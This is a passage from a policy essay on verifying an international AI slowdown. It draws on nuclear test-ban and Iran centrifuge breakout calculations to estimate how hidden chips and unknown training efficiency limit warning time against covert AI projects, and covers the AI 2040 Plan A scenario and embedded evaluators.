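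Chinese companies still publish information about their models. In October 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek's V4-Pro all had open weights. The clearest losses so far are in access to people and in the detail of some technical reports. DeepSeek gave the chip-hours for V3, for example, but not in its main account of V4's pretraining. Access to people and detailed reports would help most with estimating training efficiency. Chinese analysts have an even harder time estimating the efficiency of American training, because the leading American companies disclose less.

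### Three inspections or seven

Better sources would narrow an estimate, but a government would still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect the sites of some suspicious tremors. Daley recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven.

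Suppose 100 tremors a year look suspicious, ten of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections would give them a 27 percent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would give them a 53 percent chance. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious sites. A seismologist could help calculate these odds but could not decide whether they were good enough. Each extra inspection also gave the other side another opportunity to spy.

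Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. They never reached a compromise, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspections.

In the 1970s the American government considered a treaty "adequately verifiable" if the government could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. The Reagan administration demanded "effective verification", which also covered violations of mainly political importance. The Congressional Research Service observes that the two standards were quite similar in practice, and that no treaty is completely verifiable.

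Negotiators of an AI agreement would have to decide how large a hidden efficiency advantage they could tolerate. A secret training method twice as efficient as the best public one would halve the warning time, and one ten times as efficient would cut it to a tenth. Intelligence agencies could say which seemed more likely, but political leaders would have to choose which to prepare for.

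## Iran's centrifuges and the calculation of nuclear breakout

In one earlier case, governments did settle on how much warning was enough. Iran and six world powers agreed in 2015 to limit Iran's nuclear programme under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. Under the deal, Iran would have needed at least a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). A former White House official said the one-year goal was meant to give other countries time to respond.

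Debates about AI agreements borrow the term "breakout time" from this case. The AI and nuclear calculations both divide the work required by the work a country can do in a year. In Iran, however, inspectors could measure how efficient the centrifuges were.

### Separative work

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, while weapons-grade uranium usually contains 90 percent. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas very fast, which pushes the heavier isotope towards the wall and leaves the gas near the centre richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so operators connect 160 or more in a cascade.

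Analysts measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, give the formula:

Separative work = P × V(x_P) + W × V(x_W) − F × V(x_F)

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

F, P and W are the kilograms of uranium in the feed, product and waste, and each x is the share of uranium-235 in that stream. Making one kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes about 218 kilograms of natural uranium and 193 SWU, if the waste still contains 0.3 percent uranium-235. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025) assumes that a weapon requires 20 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, including manufacturing losses, and estimates that producing it takes about 4,000 SWU.

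A country that already has partly enriched uranium needs less additional work:

Breakout time = (work for one weapon − work already done on the stock) ÷ (number of machines × output per machine)

### The same number of machines, very different times

The European External Action Service's *Annex I*, the official text of the nuclear limits, allowed Iran to enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, its oldest model, for ten years. It also capped Iran's stockpile at 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, enriched to at most 3.67 percent, for 15 years.

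An IR-1 produces about 0.8 SWU a year, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025), so 5,060 of them produce about 4,050. The permitted stock contains some 200 kilograms of uranium and represents about 950 SWU of completed work. Iran would therefore have needed another 3,050 SWU, or about nine months of enrichment, if its weapon design required 20 kilograms, and 15 months if it required 30. The official estimate of at least a year falls between the two.

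The next table keeps the stock, the 20-kilogram weapon and the number of machines the same, and changes only the model of centrifuge.

| 5,060 centrifuges of this model | Output per machine (SWU a year) | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | 0.5 to 1.0 | 7 to 14 months |
| IR-2m | 3.67 to 5 | 6 to 9 weeks |
| IR-6 | 5.25 to 10 | 3 to 6 weeks |

*A Comprehensive Survey of Iran's Advanced Centrifuges* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2021) estimates how the machines perform in full cascades. It is the source for the lower outputs and both figures for the IR-1. The highest figure for the IR-6 is an Iranian claim. Iran Watch suspects that Iranian officials may count the weight of the gas instead of the uranium in it, which would inflate the figure by a factor of 1.47.

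The IR-6 could also be worse than the table suggests. *The IR-6 Centrifuge Needs Further Development* (Albright and Burkhard, 2022) found that it produced about two-thirds of its expected output in cascades, or roughly 3.5 SWU a year. Three years later, Goldston used inspectors' data to calculate 912 SWU a year for a cascade of 175 machines, or 5.2 per machine. The machines may have improved in between.

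### Measuring output from the uranium

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, measured how much uranium went into Iran's plants and how much enriched uranium came out. An analyst could then calculate the average output per centrifuge, without taking one apart, by putting these amounts into the separative work formula and dividing the result by the number of machines and the time they had run.

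Barzashka and Oelrich (2009), in *Response to Critiques Against Fordow Analysis*, calculated 0.44 SWU per machine per year for Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. Other analysts had often used 2 or 3. The difference mattered because Western governments had just revealed a second plant, Fordow, which Iran had secretly begun building inside a mountain to hold about 3,000 centrifuges. Barzashka and Oelrich estimated that Fordow would need four years to make one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium. Albright and Brannan (2009), in *Critique of Recent Bulletin of Atomic Scientists article*, estimated one year.

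Albright and Brannan calculated 0.6 to 0.7 SWU per centrifuge from recent production at Natanz, but thought this was too low because some of the machines inspectors counted were probably broken or idle. They expected new cascades to reach 1.0 to 1.5. Barzashka and Oelrich replied that the calculation relied on Iran's logbooks, which overstated production. The logbooks implied that output per machine had doubled to 1.0 in the autumn of 2009, whereas independently calibrated measurements showed it rising only from 0.43 to 0.49.

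Iran Watch's later figure of 0.8 is between the two positions. At that rate, Fordow would have taken 20 months. Measurement had reduced the disagreement about the machines' current output from up to sevenfold to about 1.5-fold, though it hadn't settled what they might do in future.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Flight Testing a Centrifuge* compares the inspectors' data to the first test flight of a missile, when analysts can measure performance instead of guessing it from photographs. It also acknowledges that a country might underperform on purpose, or might later fix whatever was limiting its centrifuges.

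### How the agreement dealt with efficiency

A limit of 5,060 centrifuges would have done little to constrain Iran if it could have replaced them with better ones. To preserve the breakout time with IR-6s producing 5.25 SWU each, negotiators would have had to lower the limit to about 770 machines. They instead restricted the development and use of better models.

Iran had to put its IR-2m machines into monitored storage. For ten years it could test only four advanced models with uranium, and only in small numbers, such as one IR-5 and up to ten IR-4s. After eight and a half years, it could begin testing groups of up to 30 IR-6s and IR-8s. All tests with uranium had to take place at one pilot plant in Natanz. Welded pipes in the IR-6 and IR-8 cascades mixed the enriched and depleted gas back together, so Iran learned how the machines performed but gained no enriched uranium.

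Iranian scientists could still design new centrifuges on computers, but a commission of the agreement's parties had to approve any prototype before they could build it for mechanical testing.

Inspectors also monitored the production of rotor tubes, the fast-spinning cylinders inside the machines, and bellows, the flexible joints that connect the tubes. Iran had to declare every tube and bellows it owned, along with the equipment used to make them, and inspectors could count and number the parts for 20 years. The agreement also called for a common procedure to measure the performance of the IR-1, IR-2m and IR-4, so the parties would have shared figures for the efficiency term in the breakout formula.

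The parties kept Iran's long-term research plan confidential, which made forecasts harder for everyone else. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016) had estimated a breakout time of six months in the agreement's thirteenth year, but lowered its estimate to four months after seeing the plan.

In its 2021 survey, the institute judged the research limits too weak. The critical step in developing a centrifuge is moving from single machines to small cascades, and the agreement allowed Iran to do this with the IR-6 and IR-8 from the first year. Starting in November 2019, after the United States had left the agreement and Iran had begun to exceed the agreement's limits, Iran installed seven types of centrifuge that were not in its research plan. The institute suspects that work on them had continued while the agreement was in force. It concluded that only a complete halt would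 truly limit Iran's centrifuge research.

Iran's experience with advanced centrifuges also reduced the value of returning to the limits. American officials said its breakout time would then be less than a year, because it had learned to operate better machines. The institute estimated five to six months if Iran merely stored its advanced centrifuges. Inspectors could have counted exactly the permitted number of centrifuges and still had only about half the original warning time.

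### What inspectors lost after 2021

Inspectors depend on continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that accounts for every item since the last check. In February 2021 Iran stopped giving the IAEA recordings from its centrifuge factories, and in June 2022 it made the agency remove its monitoring equipment. Some cameras returned in 2023, but Iran still withheld the recordings, which could not have shown what the factories made while the cameras were gone. According to Iran Watch, the French, German and British governments said in 2024 that the agency did not know how many centrifuges Iran had or where they were.

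Estimates for the declared plants remained fairly precise. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put breakout time at "probably less than one week", mainly because Iran had enriched so much uranium to 60 percent. Goldston calculates that Iran had done 99 percent of the work needed to enrich this stock to weapons grade.

Estimates for a hidden plant became much less certain because Iran's stock of enriched uranium made even a few missing machines dangerous. Lincy and Milhollin calculate that it takes only 96 SWU to turn 60 percent uranium into enough material for one weapon. One cascade of 175 IR-6s could do that in 38 days, but would need more than four years if it started from natural uranium. Inspectors might once have tolerated an error of a few hundred centrifuges, but no longer could. The Institute for Science and International Security (2022) expected the uncertainty to grow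 as Iran built more advanced machines.

Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment plants in June 2025, and the IAEA has not been able to inspect them since. It also hasn't verified Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which inspectors should check every month under its guidelines, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, the day before the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

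The size of Iran's uranium stock and the number and condition of its centrifuges are now uncertain. American intelligence agencies estimate that Iran would need 9 to 12 months to acquire a nuclear weapon, the same as they estimated after the June 2025 strikes, according to JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026). That estimate covers building the weapon as well as enriching the uranium.

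Even with full inspections, the one-year figure covered only part of the danger. It applied only if Iran used its declared plants, and the US government long thought that Iran was more likely to use secret ones. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that the figure had been useful for structuring the negotiations and for "selling it politically".

### How far the comparison with AI chips holds

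| | Centrifuges | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Work required | About 4,000 SWU for one weapon, from natural uranium | Unknown for a prohibited system |
| Evidence of efficiency | Weight and enrichment of the uranium | Tests of models, if the developer provides them |
| Upper limit on efficiency | Depends on the rotor's length and speed | None known |
| Time needed to improve | Years, plus new factories | As little as an afternoon, on the same chips |
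| Power for 3,000 machines | About 0.5 megawatts | About 4 megawatts |

The most important difference is that a training run produces nothing inspectors can weigh. They could measure the size of a model's weights file, but they couldn't infer from it what the model can do. Uranium-235 is neither created nor destroyed in a centrifuge, so the amount in the feed must equal the total in the product and waste. Barzashka and Oelrich used this to calculate the concentration of uranium-235 in the waste at Natanz. Inspectors have no similar rule for detecting that a developer has withheld a better model or training recipe.

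*Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment* (Glaser 2008) explains that a centrifuge's output in SWU is meant to be independent of the material it processes. Inspectors who measured that output while Iran made reactor fuel could use roughly the same number to predict how fast Iran could make weapons-grade uranium. The efficiency of a training recipe, however, can change with the task and the scale, so a measurement from permitted training runs might not apply to a prohibited one.

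Physics also limits the output of a centrifuge of a given length and speed. Glaser calculates a theoretical maximum of 5.0 SWU a year for a machine like the IR-1 and a more realistic maximum of 2.5. Even a pessimistic analyst could therefore assume that Iran's IR-1s would produce no more than about three times 0.8 SWU a year.

Better centrifuges also take a long time to develop. Iran first tested the IR-1 in the late 1990s and the IR-6, which has six to seven times the output, in 2013. If training efficiency triples each year, AI developers make an equal gain in under two years, and they can apply it to every chip they already own.

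Centrifuge operators can do something similar on a smaller scale. Glaser finds that producing a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium takes 165 SWU if they connect cascades in a suitable sequence, but 387 if they run the uranium through unmodified cascades several times. With the same machines, the second method takes 2.3 times as long. But an analyst can calculate both results in advance and plan for the faster one.

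AI chips are easier to find than centrifuges, at least by their power use. Wood and colleagues report that a typical centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square metre, about as much as a food services facility. If each machine takes up one square metre, 3,000 centrifuges would need as much power as about 340 H100s.

Existing AI models are in some ways like a stock of partly enriched uranium, since a country that starts with a strong model has less work left to do. The 2015 agreement required Iran to sell or dilute any enriched uranium above a set limit. Governments can't do the same with a model whose weights people around the world have already downloaded.

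The research ban in the MIRI draft treaty, like the limits on testing centrifuges, is meant to keep efficiency from changing while inspectors count machines. In Iran, inspectors could enforce those limits by watching rotors, uranium and a single pilot plant, but AI researchers can test many ideas on clusters too small to be registered under the draft. Inspectors under an AI agreement would also be trying to hold efficiency constant without knowing its starting value, whereas those in Iran began with a measured output for the IR-1.

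## A calculation of covert development and its breakout time

Anyone estimating how long a secret AI project would need has to assume values for most of the quantities that inspectors could measure in Iran. *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, states those assumptions explicitly. Its six authors include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *AI 2040* calls its policy Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

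### How many chips could stay hidden

Under Plan A, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can audit. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten essay by a contributor to the scenario, says they would trace about 98.5 percent of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, similarly say that about 99 percent of AI computing is in large data centres that owners could declare.

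The remaining 1.5 percent is close to the worst case in the project's own analysis, which considers a competent Chinese effort that starts a year before the deal and gives the United States no unambiguous evidence of cheating. The median estimate in *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* is that such an effort could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's AI computing. The team thinks an American project could probably divert a similar share, but has studied that case less closely.

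| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| World AI computing at the start of 2029 | About 200 million H100-equivalents |
| Share of it used for AI research and development | About half |
| Share that a covert project could divert | 0.5 percent (80 percent interval: 0.1 to 1.4) |
| Median size of a covert project, before detection | 1.5 million H100-equivalents |
| Size of the covert project in one branch of the scenario | About 500,000 H100-equivalents |

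The median of 1.5 million would be 0.5 percent of a world total of 300 million, so the two medians are consistent only if the world adds many more chips between the start of 2029 and the deal.

"Before detection" means that the estimate doesn't allow for the chance that investigators find the project later. The team thinks investigators would very likely find one with 500,000 H100-equivalents, but gives no exact odds. It is more confident that no covert project would remain by 2040, because the scenario assumes better lie detectors and ways to monitor AI without exposing secrets. The "insights" post estimates an overall risk of around 20 percent that a covert project overtakes the declared ones or comes close enough to force them to act.

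### Why the hidden project would be slow

Even 500,000 H100-equivalents would be a huge amount of hardware by present standards. At 40 percent utilisation, they could perform about 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year and repeat DeepSeek-V3's pretraining in less than five hours. Yet Astral Codex Ten reports that a project with several times as much computing power, 1.5 percent of the world's total, would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors.

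The team argues that compute drives progress and that a covert project would have far less of it than declared developers. In the branch where the covert project has 500,000 chips, declared research would use about 200 times as much compute. If progress were proportional to compute, the covert project would need 200 years to do what declared developers could do in one. With three million chips, or 1.5 percent of the world total, it would need 33 years.

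A covert project could progress faster than strict proportionality to its chip count implies, because some research needs few chips, as Barnett's catalogue of innovations shows, and the project could use whatever it learned from the declared developers. The decade estimate therefore depends on the efficiency of the project's training recipe as well as on its number of chips. If the project somehow found a recipe 33 times as efficient as the declared researchers' recipe, it could do as much effective computing on three million chips as they did on 100 million.

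### Why Plan A lets compute grow

Plan A calls for declared developers to keep making some progress, because more capable AI systems could help with safety research and because a standstill might outlast the agreement. It estimates a 50 percent chance that the deal breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. It favours getting much of that progress from more chips and restricting algorithmic progress, because ideas are harder than chips to keep inside a guarded data centre.

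The "insights" post estimates how much progress a covert project could use under three levels of secrecy. It assumes that half the progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute. A covert project can benefit from someone else's training compute only by stealing the finished model's weights.

| Policy | Progress in algorithms and data that leaks | Model weights that leak | Total progress that leaks |
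|---|---|---|---|
| Publish training code and algorithms | 67 percent | 10 percent | 38 percent |
| Let selected auditors see them and pass on safety findings | 47 percent | 1 percent | 24 percent |
| Isolate the auditors almost completely | 14 percent | 0.1 percent | 7 percent |

The post labels the first column of percentages as the share "defended", but its totals are correct only if those figures are the share that leaks.

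Plan A chooses the first policy more for reasons of safety and the concentration of power than because of covert projects. Under that policy, the share of progress that leaks depends heavily on where the progress comes from. About 56 percent of all progress would leak if 80 percent of it came from algorithms and data, compared with about 21 percent if 80 percent came from training compute. These percentages are one author's estimates, and nobody has a good way to test them.

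Extra compute also lets developers accept a "safety tax", the post's term for the efficiency lost by using safer methods. For example, developers might find that a model performs better when it reasons in internal numbers that people can't read. Under an agreement, they could all keep using models that reason in readable text and compensate with more chips.

If the agreement collapses, this strategy would leave both countries with far more computing power with which to race. The paper calls this surplus "dry tinder" and proposes that the United States build its new data centres in Mongolia and China build its own in Canada. Each country could easily threaten the other's data centres, and the owner would destroy the chips rather than let the other side seize them. Both would then be left with smaller stocks of chips, agreed in advance.

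More chips also make verification harder. A hidden stock of 1.5 million H100-equivalents is 0.5 percent of a world total of 300 million but only 0.05 percent of three billion. To keep hidden computing under the same absolute limit, inspectors would have to account for 99.95 percent of the world's chips instead of 99.5 percent.

### Objections to Plan A

The most common objection in comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement was that algorithms might suddenly improve. One critic thought researchers would probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, so controls on large data centres would come too late. Another participant disagreed, pointing out that Plan A tries to slow algorithmic progress. The critic wanted penalties for sharing advanced methods, and American and Chinese officials stationed permanently in each other's laboratories.

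Another commenter then asked what would happen after such a laboratory discovered an extremely efficient algorithm. Both governments would know about it, and each could run it without the other noticing. The critic agreed that this would still be very bad news, but thought the restrictions would at least delay the discovery. An agreement that relied on secrecy would therefore have to hold even after both parties could easily break it, when counting chips would not reassure either of them much.

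Slowing algorithmic progress while chips accumulate could also make a neglected breakthrough more powerful when somebody finds it. A covert project could still use methods that the declared developers have given up. If declared recipes stopped improving and the covert project's became three times as efficient each year, the project with 500,000 chips would make up its 200-fold disadvantage in 4.8 years. At 1.6-fold a year, it would need about 11 years. The calculation ignores growth in declared compute, and a project with so few chips for experiments would probably improve more slowly than the open field did. Still, the estimate of "more than a decade" depends on the covert researchers making only modest progress.

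Some critics of Plan A would restrict compute instead of algorithms. One of them calls this Plan A* and thinks that in many cases it could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years on its own. Algorithms would keep improving, though more slowly because researchers would have fewer chips. The restriction would be easier to enforce and would leave fewer chips available for a breakout, but more of the remaining progress would come from algorithms, which leak. Another participant estimated that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, and accepted Plan A's view that small laboratories were unlikely to find a way around the need for compute. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar share for 2012 to 2023, but their result can't rule out a different kind of discovery.

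Larsen (2026) published *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, the day after the scenario. He describes substantial uncertainty about covert projects and differing intuitions within the team. He also suggests writing a version of the scenario that limits compute, in response to criticism from the researcher Tom Davidson about dry tinder.

### How accurately outsiders can count hidden chips

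Estimates of chip smuggling give some idea of how well analysts can estimate a hidden stock. Epoch AI put the number of chips smuggled to China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so the true number could be less than half the central estimate or more than double it. Indictments and investigative reports directly pointed to nearly 300,000, and Epoch AI estimated the rest.

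China's total compute is easier to estimate because it includes legal purchases and domestic production. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates it at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 1.8 million to 4.8 million, or a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 either way. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is roughly a third of its figure for China's total, which implies a total of about two million, near the bottom of ChinaTalk's range.

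Plan A's interval for diverted compute is wider than Epoch AI's, running from a fifth of the median to 2.8 times the median. It covers what a government could hide in future, whereas Epoch AI studied what had already happened and had court records to work from. A factor of three either way is a reasonable, if slightly optimistic, round number for the uncertainty about the number of hidden chips.

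### Combining the two errors

In the formula for breakout time, the number of chips and the efficiency of the recipe multiply each other. Their errors combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle once an analyst takes logarithms. If hidden chips are known within a factor of a either way, efficiency is known within a factor of b, and the errors are independent:

Combined factor = e^√((ln a)² + (ln b)²)

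With a = 3 and b = 10, the combined factor is 12.8. If inspectors found every hidden chip, a would fall to 1, but the combined factor would fall only to 10. If they knew the efficiency to within a factor of two (b = 2), the combined factor would be 3.7, and a perfect chip count would lower it to 2.

Suppose the central estimate of a rival's breakout time is two years. The next table shows the short end of the range, which a government worried about surprise has to plan for. The middle row uses the spread that Mertens and colleagues found among models from the same developer.

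| Efficiency known within a factor of | Combined factor | Shortest breakout, hidden chips known within a factor of 3 | Shortest breakout, perfect chip count | Warning gained by counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.7 | 199 days | 365 days | 166 days |
| 6.4 | 8.6 | 84 days | 114 days | 30 days |
| 10 | 12.8 | 57 days | 73 days | 16 days |

Knowing exactly how many chips are hidden gives the government about two more weeks in which it can be confident if efficiency is uncertain by a factor of ten, and five and a half more months if the factor is two. Inspectors would gain even less by improving the count of a country's declared chips. If they already knew the total within a factor of 1.7, as in ChinaTalk's estimate for China, and efficiency were uncertain by a factor of ten, the combined uncertainty would be a factor of 10.6. An exact count would reduce that only to 10.

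The calculation addresses the value of knowing how many chips a rival has, not the value of limiting them. A more precise count only narrows the estimate of breakout time if the chips stay in place, but removing chips lengthens breakout time however efficiently the rival trains its models. If inspectors find nine-tenths of the hidden chips and the owner has to surrender them, the central estimate rises from two years to 20, and both ends of the range rise with it.

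The two errors may be correlated. A government with few hidden chips has more reason to develop an efficient recipe, so the errors would partly cancel. With a correlation of −0.5, the combined factor falls from 12.8 to 7.4. But a government that is good at keeping a large project secret may also have unusually good researchers. With a correlation of +0.5, the factor rises to 20.

Analysts also don't know how much effective compute a prohibited system requires. If that requirement were also uncertain by a factor of ten, the combined uncertainty would rise to a factor of 31, and a perfect chip count would reduce it to 26.

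### Which range the evidence supports

A factor-of-two uncertainty is realistic for a model with a report as detailed as DeepSeek-V3's, but a hidden project would not publish such a report.

The evidence for hidden recipes suggests a factor of between five and 15. Mertens and colleagues found a spread within developers of 6.4-fold either way on one test and nearly 14-fold on another, and the comparison of DeepSeek with Anthropic had an error of about 13-fold. These figures partly reflect bad data and unusual models, so a factor of ten is only a working assumption.

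The real uncertainty is probably lopsided, however, because a competent government can copy published methods, so its recipe is unlikely to be ten times worse than the best public one. If its efficiency lies between one and ten times that of the best public recipe, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale is 3.2, with an error of a factor of 3.2 either way. An analyst who had estimated two years using the public recipe should then lower the central estimate to 7.6 months. Combined with a factor of three for hidden chips, the error is only a factor of 4.9, but the shortest breakout is 47 days. The range is narrower than in the table because it excludes recipes worse than the public one, which would make breakout take longer.

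In this lopsided case, a perfect chip count lengthens the shortest breakout from 47 to 73 days, so it helps somewhat more than in the symmetrical case. Plan A's covert projects are large enough to gain much more from methods that work best at scale than a cluster of 16 chips would.

### Waiting for a better recipe

The estimates so far use the recipe that a cheat has at the start. A cheat facing a long training run might do better to wait for a more efficient recipe and start later. If the run would take B years with today's recipe, and efficiency grows at a continuous rate g, a cheat who waits t years before starting needs a total of:

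t + B × e^(−gt)

Waiting adds time directly but shortens the run. The total is smallest when the run has shrunk to exactly 1 ÷ g years, because after that each extra month of waiting saves less than a month of training. If B is longer than 1 ÷ g, the shortest possible total is:

(1 + ln(gB)) ÷ g

If B is shorter, the cheat should start at once.

Suppose a run would take four years with today's training methods, and efficiency doubles every eight months, close to the estimate by Ho and colleagues, so the rate g is 1.04 a year. The cheat finishes soonest by waiting about 16 months and then training for about 12, which takes 2.3 years in total instead of four.

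| Growth in efficiency | Waiting | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 percent a year | None | 48 months | 48 months |
| 1.6-fold a year | 16 months | 26 months | 42 months |
| Doubling every 8 months | 16 months | 12 months | 28 months |
| 10-fold a year | 12 months | 5 months | 17 months |
| 60-fold a year | 8 months | 3 months | 11 months |

The first row corresponds to a research ban that cuts research effort to a tenth and slows a threefold annual efficiency gain in proportion. There would then be no benefit to waiting, so an effective ban would protect the whole four years.

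The calculation assumes that the number of hidden chips stays the same, that the cheat gets better recipes for free, and that those recipes work equally well at the project's scale. It also assumes that the cheat can't change the recipe during the run. If every FLOP instead benefited from the latest recipe, as in the simpler formula for a breakout that starts immediately, the total would be only 19 months. Finally, it assumes that nobody finds the chips during the wait, although a longer wait gives investigators more time to look.

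The most doubtful assumption is that efficiency would keep growing at its old rate under an agreement. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which investment in compute drives algorithmic progress. If the model is right, an agreement that restricts compute would also slow the efficiency gains that a cheating party is waiting for. Under Plan A, compute keeps growing but regulation holds back algorithmic progress, so efficiency growth would depend more on whether the regulation worked.

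Growth in training efficiency also shortens the longest plausible breakout time without changing the shortest. With a central estimate of four years and a combined error of 12.8-fold, breakout could take anywhere from 3.7 months to 51 years if recipes never improved. If efficiency doubles every eight months and the cheat can wait for better recipes, the long end drops to 4.8 years. The short end stays at 3.7 months, because a cheat who already has a very efficient recipe starts immediately.

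### How large a margin to aim for

A proposal posted in September 2026, shortly before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, applies the logic of the Iran deal to an AI pause. It would limit permitted AI based on breakout time, which is how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from that limit to dangerous capabilities, and it aims for at least two to three years. It defines dangerous capabilities as fully autonomous self-improvement or the ability to carry out attacks with biological weapons.

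Its author chose this margin because AI progress is hard to predict, and wants the true figure to be at least a year so that slow institutions have time to react. An agreement that aims for three years can be wrong by a factor of about three and still leave an acceptable one year. The same error in an agreement that aims for one year would leave only four months, which is too little.

A threefold margin is enough only if outsiders know fairly well how efficiently the rival trains its models. If they know the efficiency within a factor of two, they must also know the number of hidden chips within a factor of 2.3, which is about how accurately Epoch AI estimated smuggling. With a 12.8-fold error, a breakout time intended to be three years could be less than three months. To be equally confident of a full year, governments would have to aim for almost 13 years.

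The agreement also needs a larger margin because a cheat could wait for a more efficient recipe before starting to train. If efficiency doubled every eight months, a run that would take three years with today's recipe could be finished in just over two, including the wait. To keep the total at three years, the agreement would have to ensure that the run would take eight years with today's recipe.

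To lengthen breakout time, the author proposes that governments could allow fewer chips, or move everyone's starting point back by destroying the weights of the most capable models. The author believes full self-improvement may be only one to two years away, so their gut instinct is to destroy at least the weights of GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. A pause that kept GPT-6 might give as much warning as one that kept only a weaker model but allowed twice as many chips.

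The limits would also change over time. If somebody leaked a method that made training 20 percent more efficient, the agency in charge might order the strongest permitted model destroyed and fall back on the previous one. Like the adjustable thresholds in the MIRI and Miotti drafts, this would work only for improvements the agency knew about. The order would also hardly affect a country that had secretly kept a copy of the strongest model.

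### The compute gap between the United States and China

Without an agreement, how much hardware each side has depends largely on export controls and on how many chips China can make. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms. In one scenario, the US government takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese firms rent computing power through large American cloud companies. In the other, it strictly enforces controls on smuggling and remote access, and withdraws export licences for Nvidia's H200 chip.

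| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows strongly | Gap in 2030 if it grows weakly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7-fold | 3-fold | 5-fold |
| Strict enforcement | 12-fold | 5-fold | 17-fold |

Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled path between the two scenarios. By 2030, growth in Chinese chip production matters as much as American policy, since strict enforcement with strong growth leads to the same fivefold gap as the transactional approach with weak growth.

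If both countries devoted the same share of their chips to training and ran them equally well, China would need an efficiency advantage equal to the gap to produce as much effective compute. In 2030 that advantage would be between threefold and 17-fold. If efficiency triples each year, the lower figure equals one year of progress and the higher about two years and seven months. Azhar and Petrovic credit Chinese laboratories with a four- to sevenfold advantage, which would offset every gap in the table except those under strict enforcement in 2027 and under strict enforcement with weak Chinese production in 2030. But distillation may account for part of that advantage.

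An American government might know that its hardware lead over China was exactly sevenfold and have no reason to think either side's training recipes were better. If relative efficiency were uncertain by a factor of ten either way, the government would still not know who was ahead, because the American lead in effective compute could be as large as 70-fold, or China could be ahead by a factor of 1.4. If the uncertainty were only twofold, the American lead would be between 3.5-fold and 14-fold.

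## Proposals to let outsiders see the training recipe

The most direct way to reduce uncertainty about a rival's efficiency is to examine the training recipe where developers use it. Outsiders could work inside an AI company, read published code, or use computers that check a claim without showing the code behind it. All three cover only laboratories that a country has declared, and the most revealing ones also help the rival train more efficiently.

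### Evaluators inside the company

In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to slow down so that safety work could keep up. First, each leading company would give a team of outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training pipelines as well as finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei considers the evaluators essential for verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

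The follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposes principles for legislation, including embedded evaluators and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

Anthropic had already started on the first step. In October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR now had employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto their conclusions but can require them to remove sensitive information. Anthropic gives compute and training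 information as examples of what it can't publish, and outsiders need that information to estimate efficiency.

### What METR could learn about efficiency

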